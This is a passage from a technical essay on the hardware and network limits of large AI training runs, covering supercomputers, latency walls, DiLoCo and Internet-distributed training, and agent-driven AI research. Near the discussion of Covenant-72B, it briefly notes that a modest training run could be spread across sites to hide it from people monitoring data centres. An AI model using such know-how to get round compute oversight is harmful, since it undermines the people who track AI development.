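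The team solved nearly all of these problems in software, without changing the machine's basic design. But the work took experts on every layer of the system and help from NVIDIA and from HPE, which built Alps. The core of the project lasted about eight months. An AI that had to set up its own training on such a machine would need the same skills, or people willing to do the work for it.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which continues training the first models rather than starting a larger run. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on another 2 trillion tokens, now including images and sound, on 2,048 GPUs. Utilisation in the main stages ranged from 20% to 33%. Start-up, checkpoints and stalls before failures cut the overall rate by roughly another 30%.

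The main stages took 101 separate jobs, averaging about seven hours each. Some jobs ended because of failures, and others because the team's time on the machine ran out. For about two weeks another project needed all of Alps, so training continued only at night and on weekends. Some old problems came back in new forms, but the engineers found them faster because they had seen similar ones in 2025.

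### How the machines differ

Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, is a public research supercomputer that its designers planned for AI from the start. It therefore helps to distinguish the features AI needs from those a shared machine happens to have. The table compares it with Frontier, Alps and the cluster on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model.

| | Frontier | Alps (GH200 section) | Isambard-AI | Meta's Llama 3 cluster |
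|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 75,264 (two per card) | 10,752 | 5,448 | 16,384 used for the largest model |
| 16-bit matrix speed divided by 64-bit | 4 | about 15 | about 15 | about 15 |
| Network link per card, each way | 25 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Network layout | Dragonfly | Dragonfly | Dragonfly | Fat tree |
| Main storage | Mostly hard disks, with some SSDs | Hard disks and SSDs | SSDs only | Servers with SSDs |
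| Users | Many sciences | Many sciences | Mainly AI research | One company |

Processors built for simulation differ most clearly from those built for AI in numerical precision. AMD gave Frontier's GPUs many circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations use, and language models leave most of those circuits idle. A simulation machine can still train a language model, but each of its chips does less of the arithmetic needed for training than a chip designed for AI.

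The network matters less than it might appear from the table. A dragonfly network arranges its switches in groups and links the groups directly to one another, while a fat tree has layers of switches. Fat trees suit collective operations well because many nodes can reach each other through few switches, but they need a lot of expensive optical cable. Lockwood judged from the Oak Ridge results that Frontier's dragonfly was just as capable for this work. The slower links on Alps should also add little time. By the formula 2F/(3TB), with as much text per copy of the model as Meta used, exchanging gradients would take about 3% of computing time on Alps, compared with 2% on Meta's cluster.

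Storage was a problem on Alps mainly because other users shared it. The Apertus training set took up only 63 TB, which is little for a run of several months. AI clusters often keep such data on SSDs inside the nodes, where other users' jobs can't slow access to it.

Scheduling differs for a similar reason. Research centres limit how long one job can run. On Alps the limit was 48 hours, even after CSCS had extended it for Apertus, so each job had to submit the next one to the queue. A company can give one run most of a cluster for months. Research centres and companies often use the same scheduling program, Slurm, so the difference is in who gets priority.

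AI clusters also break down. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, on four times as many GPUs as Apertus used. Alps may have been less reliable per GPU, but the published figure of "a few hours" is too vague to show by how much.

Isambard-AI has the same GH200s and the same make of network as Alps, with four GPUs in each node. Its designers put more effort into fast storage, frequent software updates and access through a web browser, like a cloud service. HPE built both machines, so the resemblance partly reflects HPE's product range. Still, the designers set out to build a research machine for AI and chose nearly the same hardware that CSCS was already using for simulations.

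### How long Frontier would need

Epoch AI's largest published estimate for one model, as of September 2025, was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. That is 74 times the Apertus figure. Frontier's 75,264 GPUs each have a 16-bit peak of 191.5 trillion FLOP per second, so at the 32% utilisation of the trillion-parameter test the whole machine would do

75,264 × 191.5 × 10¹² × 0.32 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

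and the run would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.4 years.

The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out failures and assumes that the speed per GPU would stay the same on 24 times as many GPUs as Dash and colleagues tested. With their settings, Frontier would hold 147 copies of the model, and each training step would use about 480 million tokens. They knew of no openly released model trained with more than 16 million tokens per step, and warned that learning could become unstable with very large batches.

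Keeping the batch at 16 million tokens would leave each copy with about 54 sequences of text for its 64 pipeline stages. By the formula (p − 1)/m, the GPUs would spend more time idle than working, and the run would take about seven years. Engineers could probably find a better arrangement, but they couldn't use the one from the test unchanged.

Poor efficiency explains only a small part of the 3.4 years. If Frontier reached the 43% utilisation that Meta achieved on 8,192 GPUs, the run would still take 2.6 years. Frontier is too small. Its 16-bit peak equals that of about 14,600 H100s, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3, and finishing the run in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 146,000. Frontier's design accounts for some of the shortfall, because chips with less 64-bit arithmetic could have done more of the work that language models need. But at the rate behind the 3.4-year figure,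 Frontier could do all the arithmetic for Apertus in 17 days.

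## 2023–2026: how delay and slow links limit one training run

Frontier would need more than three years for a run the size of Grok 4. A larger cluster would shorten the run, but only up to a point. As a run spreads over more processors, each gets a smaller share of every training step and eventually spends more time moving data than doing arithmetic. Beyond that, message delays set a minimum time per step that extra processors can't reduce.

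*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) mathematically models how delay and slow links limit a training run. It estimates that a three-month run on the technology of the time would become inefficient at about 10²⁸ FLOP and impossible at about 10³¹ FLOP.

### Why each processor's share shrinks

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. By the 2022 Chinchilla rule of thumb, such a model makes the best use of a given amount of computing if it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters then takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP.

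Making the model ten times larger therefore multiplies the total arithmetic by 100. If the batch stays the same, the arithmetic in each step grows tenfold, so the run needs ten times as many steps. To finish in the same three months, the cluster has to do each step in a tenth of the time. That takes 100 times as many GPUs, each doing a tenth as much arithmetic per step as before.

The table shows this for a 90-day run with a batch of 4 million tokens. The calculation uses a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each H100, a rate that becomes unrealistic in the lower rows.

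| Parameters | Training FLOP | Time available per step | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 seconds | 39,000 |
| 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.16 seconds | 3.9 million |
| 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 16 milliseconds | 390 million |
| 430 trillion | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 3.6 milliseconds | 7 billion |

Small shares are inefficient because a processor reuses each number fewer times when the matrices are smaller. Halving the width of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices about 900 wide to keep its arithmetic units busy. With smaller matrices, those units sit idle while the chip reads data from its memory.

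Links between nodes are much slower than memory, so the slices of a parameter matrix have to be much larger. For a node of eight H100s on an ordinary network, each slice has to be about 26,000 numbers on a side, which is larger than even GPT-3's whole matrices.

To find the limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searched for the fastest combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism for each size of run. They defined the limit as the point where utilisation fell below 80% of what one GPU can sustain alone. Dense models reached it at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the older A100s. The H100 is faster, but its arithmetic had improved more than its memory and links, so it reaches the limit at a smaller run size.

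A laboratory could go past this threshold by paying for hardware that sits idle part of the time. While bandwidth is the limit, utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the cluster still makes training about 60–70% faster. Once latency is the limit, doubling the cluster does not speed up training.

### The critical batch size

A larger batch would ease both limits, because each step would contain more work and the run would need fewer steps. Whether this helps depends on how much the model learns from the extra data in each step.

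The gradient that a program calculates from a batch is an estimate. A different sample of text would give a slightly different one, and a larger sample gives a more accurate one. Once the estimate is good, more data improves it very little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from a 2018 paper by McCandlish and colleagues, in which one step achieves this share of the most that any batch could achieve:

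1/(1 + b_crit/b)

Here b is the batch size and b_crit is the critical batch size. A step at b = b_crit makes half of the maximum progress, and a step at ten times that size makes 91%. The larger step therefore uses ten times as much data and computing for 1.8 times as much progress.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because the model's remaining errors become harder to detect in a small sample of text. In their main calculation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger can use a batch about 2.2 times larger. The number of tokens grows much faster, so larger runs need more steps.

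They considered this the most important open question about the limits, and thought it had received little attention for its importance.

### The shortest possible step

The latency limit is simple enough to derive directly. Let B be the batch in tokens, T the length of the run and t the shortest time in which a cluster can complete a step. A dense model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so it needs 20N/B steps, one after another. The run can finish in time only if

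(20N/B) × t ≤ T

and therefore

N ≤ BT/(20t)

Putting the largest possible N into 120N² gives

FLOP ≈ 0.3(BT/t)²

This formula does not include the number of processors. As with Amdahl's law, the limit comes from the work that must be done in sequence, which here is the training steps and the layers within each step.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer. A step runs through them once forwards and once backwards, so it contains 400 multiplications in sequence. They measured that an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny multiplication, and they allow about as much again for sending the result to other GPUs. With 9 microseconds for each multiplication, a step takes at least

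t = 400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

For B = 4 million tokens and T = 7.8 million seconds (three months), the formula gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, for a model of about 430 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, calls this limit the "latency wall" and gets about the same result assuming 120 layers.

A training run could reach this limit only if its GPUs were idle most of the time. Keeping them busy requires a pipeline with many microbatches, which makes the shortest possible step about three times longer. Because the maximum FLOP is inversely proportional to the square of the step time, the limit for an efficient run is about nine times lower, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

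Latency barely affects current training runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that during the training of Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, a single matrix multiplication on one GPU took about a millisecond, more than 100 times the 9-microsecond latency.

### How far away the limits are

In 2024, when the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI expected runs to reach the efficiency threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. That is a 400-fold increase, which would take closer to four years at Epoch AI's own growth rate of four to five times per year. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold. At the same growth rate, counting from the date of that estimate in September 2025, runs would reach the threshold in about early 2028.

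The latency limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP is another thousand times higher. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 H100 rental prices, so a laboratory would probably run out of money before it reached the latency limit.

Both estimates are rough. The formula squares B, T and t, so a threefold error in any of them changes the answer ninefold. The model is too optimistic because it leaves out breakdowns and assumes experts always receive equal numbers of tokens. But it may be too pessimistic about batch size. Engineers testing Alps used a batch of 16.8 million tokens, and if a large run could do the same without waste, the latency wall would be about 18 times higher.

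This table shows how changes in hardware or training would move the efficiency threshold for dense models on H100s. The row for a moderate increase in batch growth uses a formula that Epoch AI took from Zhang and colleagues (2024), and the row for a faster increase uses one from DeepSeek.

| Change | Training becomes inefficient at |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
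| NVIDIA's fast in-node links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links everywhere and delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10³¹ |
| The same, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ |
| Batch grows moderately faster with the size of the run | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch grows much faster | 3 × 10³³ |

A better network therefore helps a great deal only if bandwidth and latency improve together. Epoch AI notes that since 2017, latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of GPU hardware. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks extend the fast links to more GPUs, but their chips also do arithmetic faster, which makes communication more of a bottleneck.

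Finding a way to use larger batches could help more than any of the hardware changes, and so could making models wider and shallower, because fewer layers mean fewer multiplications in sequence. Neither needs a new machine, so researchers, or an AI that does research, could look for either on an existing cluster. Nobody knows how much of this gain is available. The most favourable row extrapolates a rule from small runs to runs many orders of magnitude larger, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it rather optimistic.

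### How long a run is worth continuing

The other quantity in the formula is T, the length of the run. The limit rises with the square of T, so a nine-month run could be nine times larger than a three-month one. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs are not worth doing if they take longer than about 8.6 months (range 6 to 14).

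A very long run is a mistake because chips and methods improve while it continues. Suppose a laboratory wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. Starting T years earlier gives it T years of computing, but with the chips and methods available at the start. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computing is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI puts improvement at 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times a year for hardware per dollar. Together these give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year, so T is about 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

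If AI researchers raised algorithmic progress to tenfold a year, the same calculation would give a run of 4.6 months, and the latency wall would be less than a third as high as for a run of 8.6 months. A laboratory whose methods improve quickly has less use for a giant run because it would soon have a better way to train the model.

### DiLoCo step by step

The limits above apply to ordinary training, in which all copies of a model exchange gradients at every step. Slow links make such frequent exchanges impossible long before the run gets large. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which avoids much of the problem by exchanging updates less often.

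DiLoCo divides the processors into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out the method, which repeats this cycle:

1. All groups start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each group trains alone on its own text for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser. These are the inner steps.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from θ. The difference records how far, and in which direction, its copy has moved.
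4. The groups average their differences to get a single update, Δ.
5. An outer optimiser uses Δ as if it were a gradient and changes θ. Every group receives the new θ, and the next cycle begins.

If the outer optimiser simply subtracts Δ, the result is the average of all the copies. The DiLoCo researchers found that adding momentum gave much better models. In its simplest form, momentum keeps a running total m of earlier updates:

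m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − γm

where β sets how much of the earlier updates to keep, and γ sets the size of the change. If the groups keep moving the model in the same direction, the changes build up. If they move it back and forth, the changes partly cancel. DiLoCo uses a variant called Nesterov momentum.

The groups exchange data once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. This is no longer the same calculation as ordinary training, because each group mostly works from parameters that the others don't have, so researchers have to test whether the model still learns as well.

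### The 70-billion-parameter model on a slow link

Suppose each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is in a different city, with one 1 Gbit/s connection to the rest. The accelerators within a city still have fast links to each other, so a step still takes 4.1 seconds of computing. But each copy has to send about 280 GB (2,240 Gbit) per exchange, which takes about 2,240 seconds.

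| Arrangement | Computing between exchanges | Time for one exchange | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 16-bit numbers | 4.1 seconds | 2,240 seconds | 0.2% |
| Exchange every 500 steps, 16-bit | 2,050 seconds | 2,240 seconds | 48% |
| Exchange every 500 steps, 4-bit | 2,050 seconds | 560 seconds | 79% |
| The same, with computing during the exchange | 2,050 seconds | 560 seconds | nearly 100% |

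Distance hardly matters here, because even a 100-millisecond delay is negligible in an exchange that takes 560 seconds. Rogers said in 2001 that slow networks would make an AI's performance peak early. That would have been true of this model if training had included an exchange at every step.

In the last row of the table, groups must keep training while their updates are travelling. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, does this by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times. With 25 fragments, the groups in the example would exchange one every 20 steps. Each exchange would take about 22 seconds at 4 bits, which fits within the 82 seconds that 20 steps take. The updated fragment would therefore arrive five or six steps late, but in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments a small delay made little difference to the model. Streaming also reduces the peak load on the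 link, because the groups never send the whole model at once.

An interval of 500 steps is longer than most recent large runs have used. Douillard and colleagues used 24 steps in their main experiments, and the largest Internet run described below used 30. With 30 steps, the example run spends 560 seconds communicating for every 123 seconds of computing, even at 4 bits. Such a run needs either faster links or much stronger compression.

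### Does the model learn as well?

Douillard and colleagues provide the best comparison with ordinary training, because they kept the model and data the same. They trained a dense model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with eight DiLoCo groups. With ordinary training, the model averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on tests with images. With DiLoCo, it averaged 69.8 and 58.8. A mixture-of-experts model scored 68.4 on text with ordinary training and 67.9 with DiLoCo. Results were similar for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters.

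These differences are about the size expected from chance. But test averages are a coarser measure than the training error itself and could hide a small loss of quality. Even the largest of these models is also far smaller than those that laboratories sell. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew, which agrees with earlier work on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training. If that trend continues, the largest runs would lose the least by using DiLoCo.

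Adding more groups is harder because it reduces quality. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) links this loss to the smaller batch that each group sees, which makes its optimiser's estimates noisier. In *DistP*, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) show why adjusting the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, isn't enough to correct this.

Suppose a laboratory uses four times as many groups but the same total text. Each group then takes a quarter as many steps. In the theory that Jovanović and colleagues use, a group would need to double its learning rate to compensate. But its gradients are as noisy as before, so doubling the rate also doubles the effect of the noise. If the laboratory instead keeps the original groups and gives each a batch four times larger, the noise halves and the doubled rate works. So adding groups causes a problem much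 like the critical batch size, however fast the links are.

Jovanović and colleagues also developed rules for choosing the settings of a large run from tests on a small one. On an 823-million-parameter model, the rules gave an error 8.1% lower than an earlier DiLoCo recipe, without extra tuning. The improvement is encouraging for the method, but it also suggests that some DiLoCo results depend heavily on settings that would take a lot of computing to find by trial and error at full size.

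### Separate groups and breakdowns

The original DiLoCo still makes every group wait for the slowest one. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a version described by Douillard and colleagues, a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready. If a group breaks down, the others continue, and the failed group copies the current parameters when it returns.

This deals with interruptions, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out. When Meta trained Llama 3, interruptions averaged one per GPU every 5.8 years. At that rate, the 3.9 million H100s in the first table would have one about every 47 seconds. If all of them had to stop each time, the run would hardly progress.

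Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time if it could continue with the remaining chips. Splitting the chips into eight separate groups raised this to 88%. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement for a wider audience, compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for ordinary training that can't continue with fewer chips. The fairer comparison is with 58%. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used thousands of chips.

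Training can produce a worse model if the central program accepts each chip group's update as soon as it arrives. In a test with two generations of Google's chips running at different speeds, this lowered the average text score from 54.4 to 51.4. When the program waited briefly for other groups to catch up, the score was 55.3, and the chips were still never idle.

Douillard reports that his team at Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 Gbit/s. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. The team calculated that, across eight data centres, the method would require 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training.

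### The largest runs over the Internet

Other groups have trained models over ordinary Internet connections, partly so that people without a large cluster can take part. An early result, DisTrO from the start-up Nous Research, attracted attention. Clark reported in *Import AI 384* in 2024 that it had cut traffic by a factor of 857 while training a 1.2-billion-parameter model, with no loss on tests. Nous thought a factor of 1,000 to 3,000 might be possible. The report was short and preliminary, the model was small, and Clark said the method could turn out to be nothing.

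Later runs were much larger. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model with the same number of layers and width as the example. In March 2026 they described it as the largest run of its kind. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, contributed to each exchange of updates. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so it was computing 94.5% of the time.

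The exchange was short because the updates were tiny. Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. It used 2 bits for each number and 12 bits for its position, which comes to

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block

or about 0.22 bits per parameter. This is 146 times less than sending every number in 32 bits. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

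But the reported link speeds don't fit these figures. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. At those speeds, a participant would need 143 seconds to upload one update and more than 10 minutes to download 20. Seventy seconds is plausible if the limits applied to each of the eight GPUs, or were in megabytes instead of megabits. The links may therefore have been about eight times faster than the stated limits suggest. If those limits are correct for a whole node, participants would have been computing only about 61% of the time.

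Unlike the ring exchange of ordinary data parallelism, this method also slows as more participants join, because each one downloads every other participant's update.

The table compares the Internet runs with two models that other developers trained on ordinary clusters. The training FLOP are 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

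| Model | Where | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| K2 | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

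Covenant-72B did about as well as the two cluster models overall. It beat K2 on three of seven tests and did worse on the other four. This shows that training over the Internet can produce a competent large model. The results don't rule out that slow links made the model worse, because the models learned from different text, LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and nobody trained the same 72-billion-parameter model on a cluster for comparison. When progress stalled late in training, the team reduced the size of the outer update.

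DiLoCo and its relatives need enough memory in one place for a complete copy of the model, which excludes most home computers. *Agora* (2026) describes a run that instead split the model between participants, using pipeline parallelism over the Internet. In 40 days, 330 computers, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. The run showed that the Internet can carry the traffic between parts of a model, but the training took only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the rate in the example, 19 H100s in two or three nodes could do that in the same time.

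Slow links are also still a problem for the basic method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at a 2026 conference, points out that the outer exchange involves a lot of data and that a slow or broken participant can hold it up. Its method lets groups settle for approximate agreement so that they can keep computing during part of the exchange. The paper reports tests on models of up to about a billion parameters.

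Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computing as Grok 4. At the same rate, the same participants would need more than 200 years for a run of Grok 4's size. Someone who wanted to hide a training run from people watching large data centres could spread a modest one over many sites, but a run at the scale of the largest laboratories would still need hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Google's method suits that scale better because it links whole data centres, each with its own fast network.

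### Are giant machines still necessary?

Glenn Lockwood, who had pointed out that the trillion-parameter test on Frontier lasted only ten steps, thinks the largest machines have become less important for another reason. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), he argues that laboratories no longer get enough benefit from making single runs bigger. He had worked on Microsoft's AI clusters and by then worked for VAST, which sells data storage for AI. The essay is based on a short conference talk from spring 2026, and he describes it as partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly opinion.

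Lockwood's main example is a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Microsoft had built a giant cluster to train it. OpenAI charged about 15 times as much per token for it as for its usual model and withdrew it within months. Meanwhile, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was a great success. Lockwood infers from the release dates and Microsoft's announcements that OpenAI trained the reasoning model on a smaller, older machine, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

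He also had data from a couple of dozen commercial training runs, which suggested to him that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days rather than huge ones for months. Short runs are easier to staff, and a laboratory loses much less if it finds out after a few hours, rather than weeks, that a model isn't learning. He doesn't explain how representative these runs were.

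Part of this argument is a reason to want a large machine. Lockwood says a run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs would take three days on 100,000. That would be roughly true if the batch could grow tenfold without waste. If the total batch stays the same, each copy processes a tenth as much text per step, and the exchange of gradients grows from about 2% of computing time to about 20% in the example. The critical batch size therefore limits how far a laboratory can shorten a run by adding GPUs.

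Companies were also still building giant clusters when Lockwood wrote. Microsoft's Fairwater design connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one network to train a model together. Amazon's Rainier has nearly half a million of Amazon's own chips, for training future versions of Anthropic's Claude. Lockwood attributes this mostly to sunk cost. Microsoft bought the Wisconsin site for Fairwater in 2023, when larger runs still looked like the best way forward, and such a site takes years to finish.

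Sunk cost can explain why Microsoft completed that site, but it explains less well why the company is building several and intends to use them together for single training runs. The construction shows that companies with better information than Lockwood were still paying for the option of larger runs. It doesn't on its own show that they expect such runs, because they may also want the machines for running models or for many small experiments. If Microsoft can train one model across several regions, even the largest runs won't need all their processors in one place.

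## 2025–2026: what automated AI research asks of a machine

Besides doing large training runs on their clusters, laboratories run finished models, test ideas on small ones and write a great deal of code. Since 2025, AI agents have taken over a growing share of this other work. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its input, takes an action such as editing a file or starting a job, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or somebody stops it.

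In 2001 Rogers and Yudkowsky argued about the communication needs of a program that nobody had written. Such programs now exist, so we can estimate how much data they move.

### The loop at present

Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and reporting the results. In a typical round, a researcher picks a goal, such as a model that learns more from the same text. An agent reads the existing code and earlier results, changes the training program, starts a small run, reads the log and tries something else. If a change works, people test it at a larger scale and may include it in the next big run. The model from that run then powers the next agents.

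Agents also help train new models directly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They add that the 81-page technical report on the model doesn't mention this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text produced by the company's researchers' agents into Epoch AI's categories of work. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown noticeably since. High-level planning was still a minimal share.

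### Running one model

If each matrix of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is split over eight GPUs, the GPUs have to combine partial results twice in each of the 80 layers, or 160 times per token. Each time, they add up lists of 8,192 two-byte numbers. With the ring method, each GPU sends about 4.6 MB to produce one token, which is about four bytes of text.

The delays are a bigger problem than the amount of data. At 100 tokens per second, the GPUs have 10 milliseconds per token, or about 62 microseconds for each exchange and its arithmetic. An exchange around a ring of eight GPUs takes 14 stages. At 4 microseconds per stage between nodes, the delays alone take 56 microseconds, compared with about 4 microseconds inside a node, where each stage takes 0.3. Other methods need fewer stages, but a model that has to write quickly should still run within one node or one rack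 with fast links. DeepSeek's calculation for its own model led to a similar conclusion.

The shortage of memory bandwidth that Leitl described also applies here. When a model writes a token for one agent, it uses each two-byte parameter for one multiplication and one addition, so it needs 1 byte from memory per FLOP. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU can fetch only about 0.005 bytes for each FLOP it can perform. But a GPU can fetch a parameter once and use it for many agents, and with about 200 agents, fetching the parameters takes about as long as the arithmetic. The gain is smaller for agents with long histories, because the GPU has to fetch each agent's history separately. Even so, current hardware is much better suited to running many agents at once than to running one agent very fast.

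### Traffic between agents

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at a time doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Suppose each of them writes 100 tokens per second without stopping, at 4 bytes per token. Together they produce

30,000 × 100 × 4 bytes = 12 MB/s

which is slightly less than one Fast Ethernet link could carry in 2000. Agents also read files and logs, but if that made the traffic a thousand times larger, it would still take up only a quarter of one modern 50 GB/s link.

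If every agent read everything the others wrote, each would receive 3 million tokens per second. The network could deliver that, at 12 MB/s per agent, but a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to read it, or about 1,000 H100s per agent. Because the limit is compute, agents would have to summarise and choose what to read even if the links were faster.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic project in which nine agents shared their findings through a common forum. If each agent writes 100 tokens per second, the nine together write 3.6 KB/s, about half of what a telephone modem carried in 2000. The setup resembles the one Yudkowsky suggested for the Internet, except that each worker is now a complete language model on its own fast hardware.

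### Small experiments and reinforcement learning

Separate experiments need almost no communication. A node receives the code and data at the start and returns a score and a log at the end. If 1,000 nodes each run a three-hour experiment and send back 10 MB, their combined output averages about 1 MB/s.

Many useful experiments are small. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran a nine-hour comparison on three A100s. Clark's *Import AI 463* describes an NVIDIA project in which coding agents improve the programs that control robot arms. Each robot station has one workstation with a single gaming GPU. Groups of eight agents found good solutions sooner than smaller groups, although the robots stood idle while their agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model.

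Reinforcement learning needs more from the hardware. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The machines that make the attempts send them to the trainer, which sends back new parameters. The text of 10,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each takes up 800 MB, while each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB of new parameters.

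An attempt of that length takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens per second. A node with eight 50 GB/s links can load the new parameters in about a third of a second, so the transfer adds little time on a cluster. Over a 1 Gbit/s Internet connection, it would take 19 minutes. The copies could keep working with the old parameters in the meantime, but training would then use attempts by an outdated model, and it becomes less reliable as the gap between the old and new models grows.

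The table adds one large training run for comparison, using the 70-billion-parameter example.

| Work | What the machines exchange | Amount | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running one model | Partial results in every layer | 4.6 MB per GPU per token | Fast links within a node or rack |
| Many agents | Text | 12 MB/s for 30,000 agents | Almost any network |
| Separate small experiments | Code and data, then scores and logs | ~1 MB/s for 1,000 experiments | Almost any network |
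| Reinforcement learning | Attempts one way, new parameters the other | 0.8 GB and 140 GB per copy, each round | Ordinary cluster network |
| One large training run | Gradients and partial results | ~300 GB per GPU per step | Fast links within nodes and a good network between them |

Only the first and last of these need fast links all the time, and clusters built for training already have them. Laboratories also value being able to move processors between jobs. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week the number of GPUs assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A machine built around one model or one theory of intelligence, like de Garis's, couldn't have been reused so easily.

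### Improvements with an automatic score

The clearest results come from tasks where a program can score each attempt. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a piece of code. It runs and scores each new version, then bases further changes on the best ones. This is close to the evolutionary search Leitl wanted, except that a language model suggests the mutations.

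Google reported three gains in its own computing:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.
- A better way of dividing up matrix multiplications made one program used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster. That cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A low-level program for another common part of language models, called attention, became up to 32.5% faster.

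Amdahl's law explains why making one program 23% faster cut the total running time by only 1%. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so to save 1% overall, it must have accounted for only about 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

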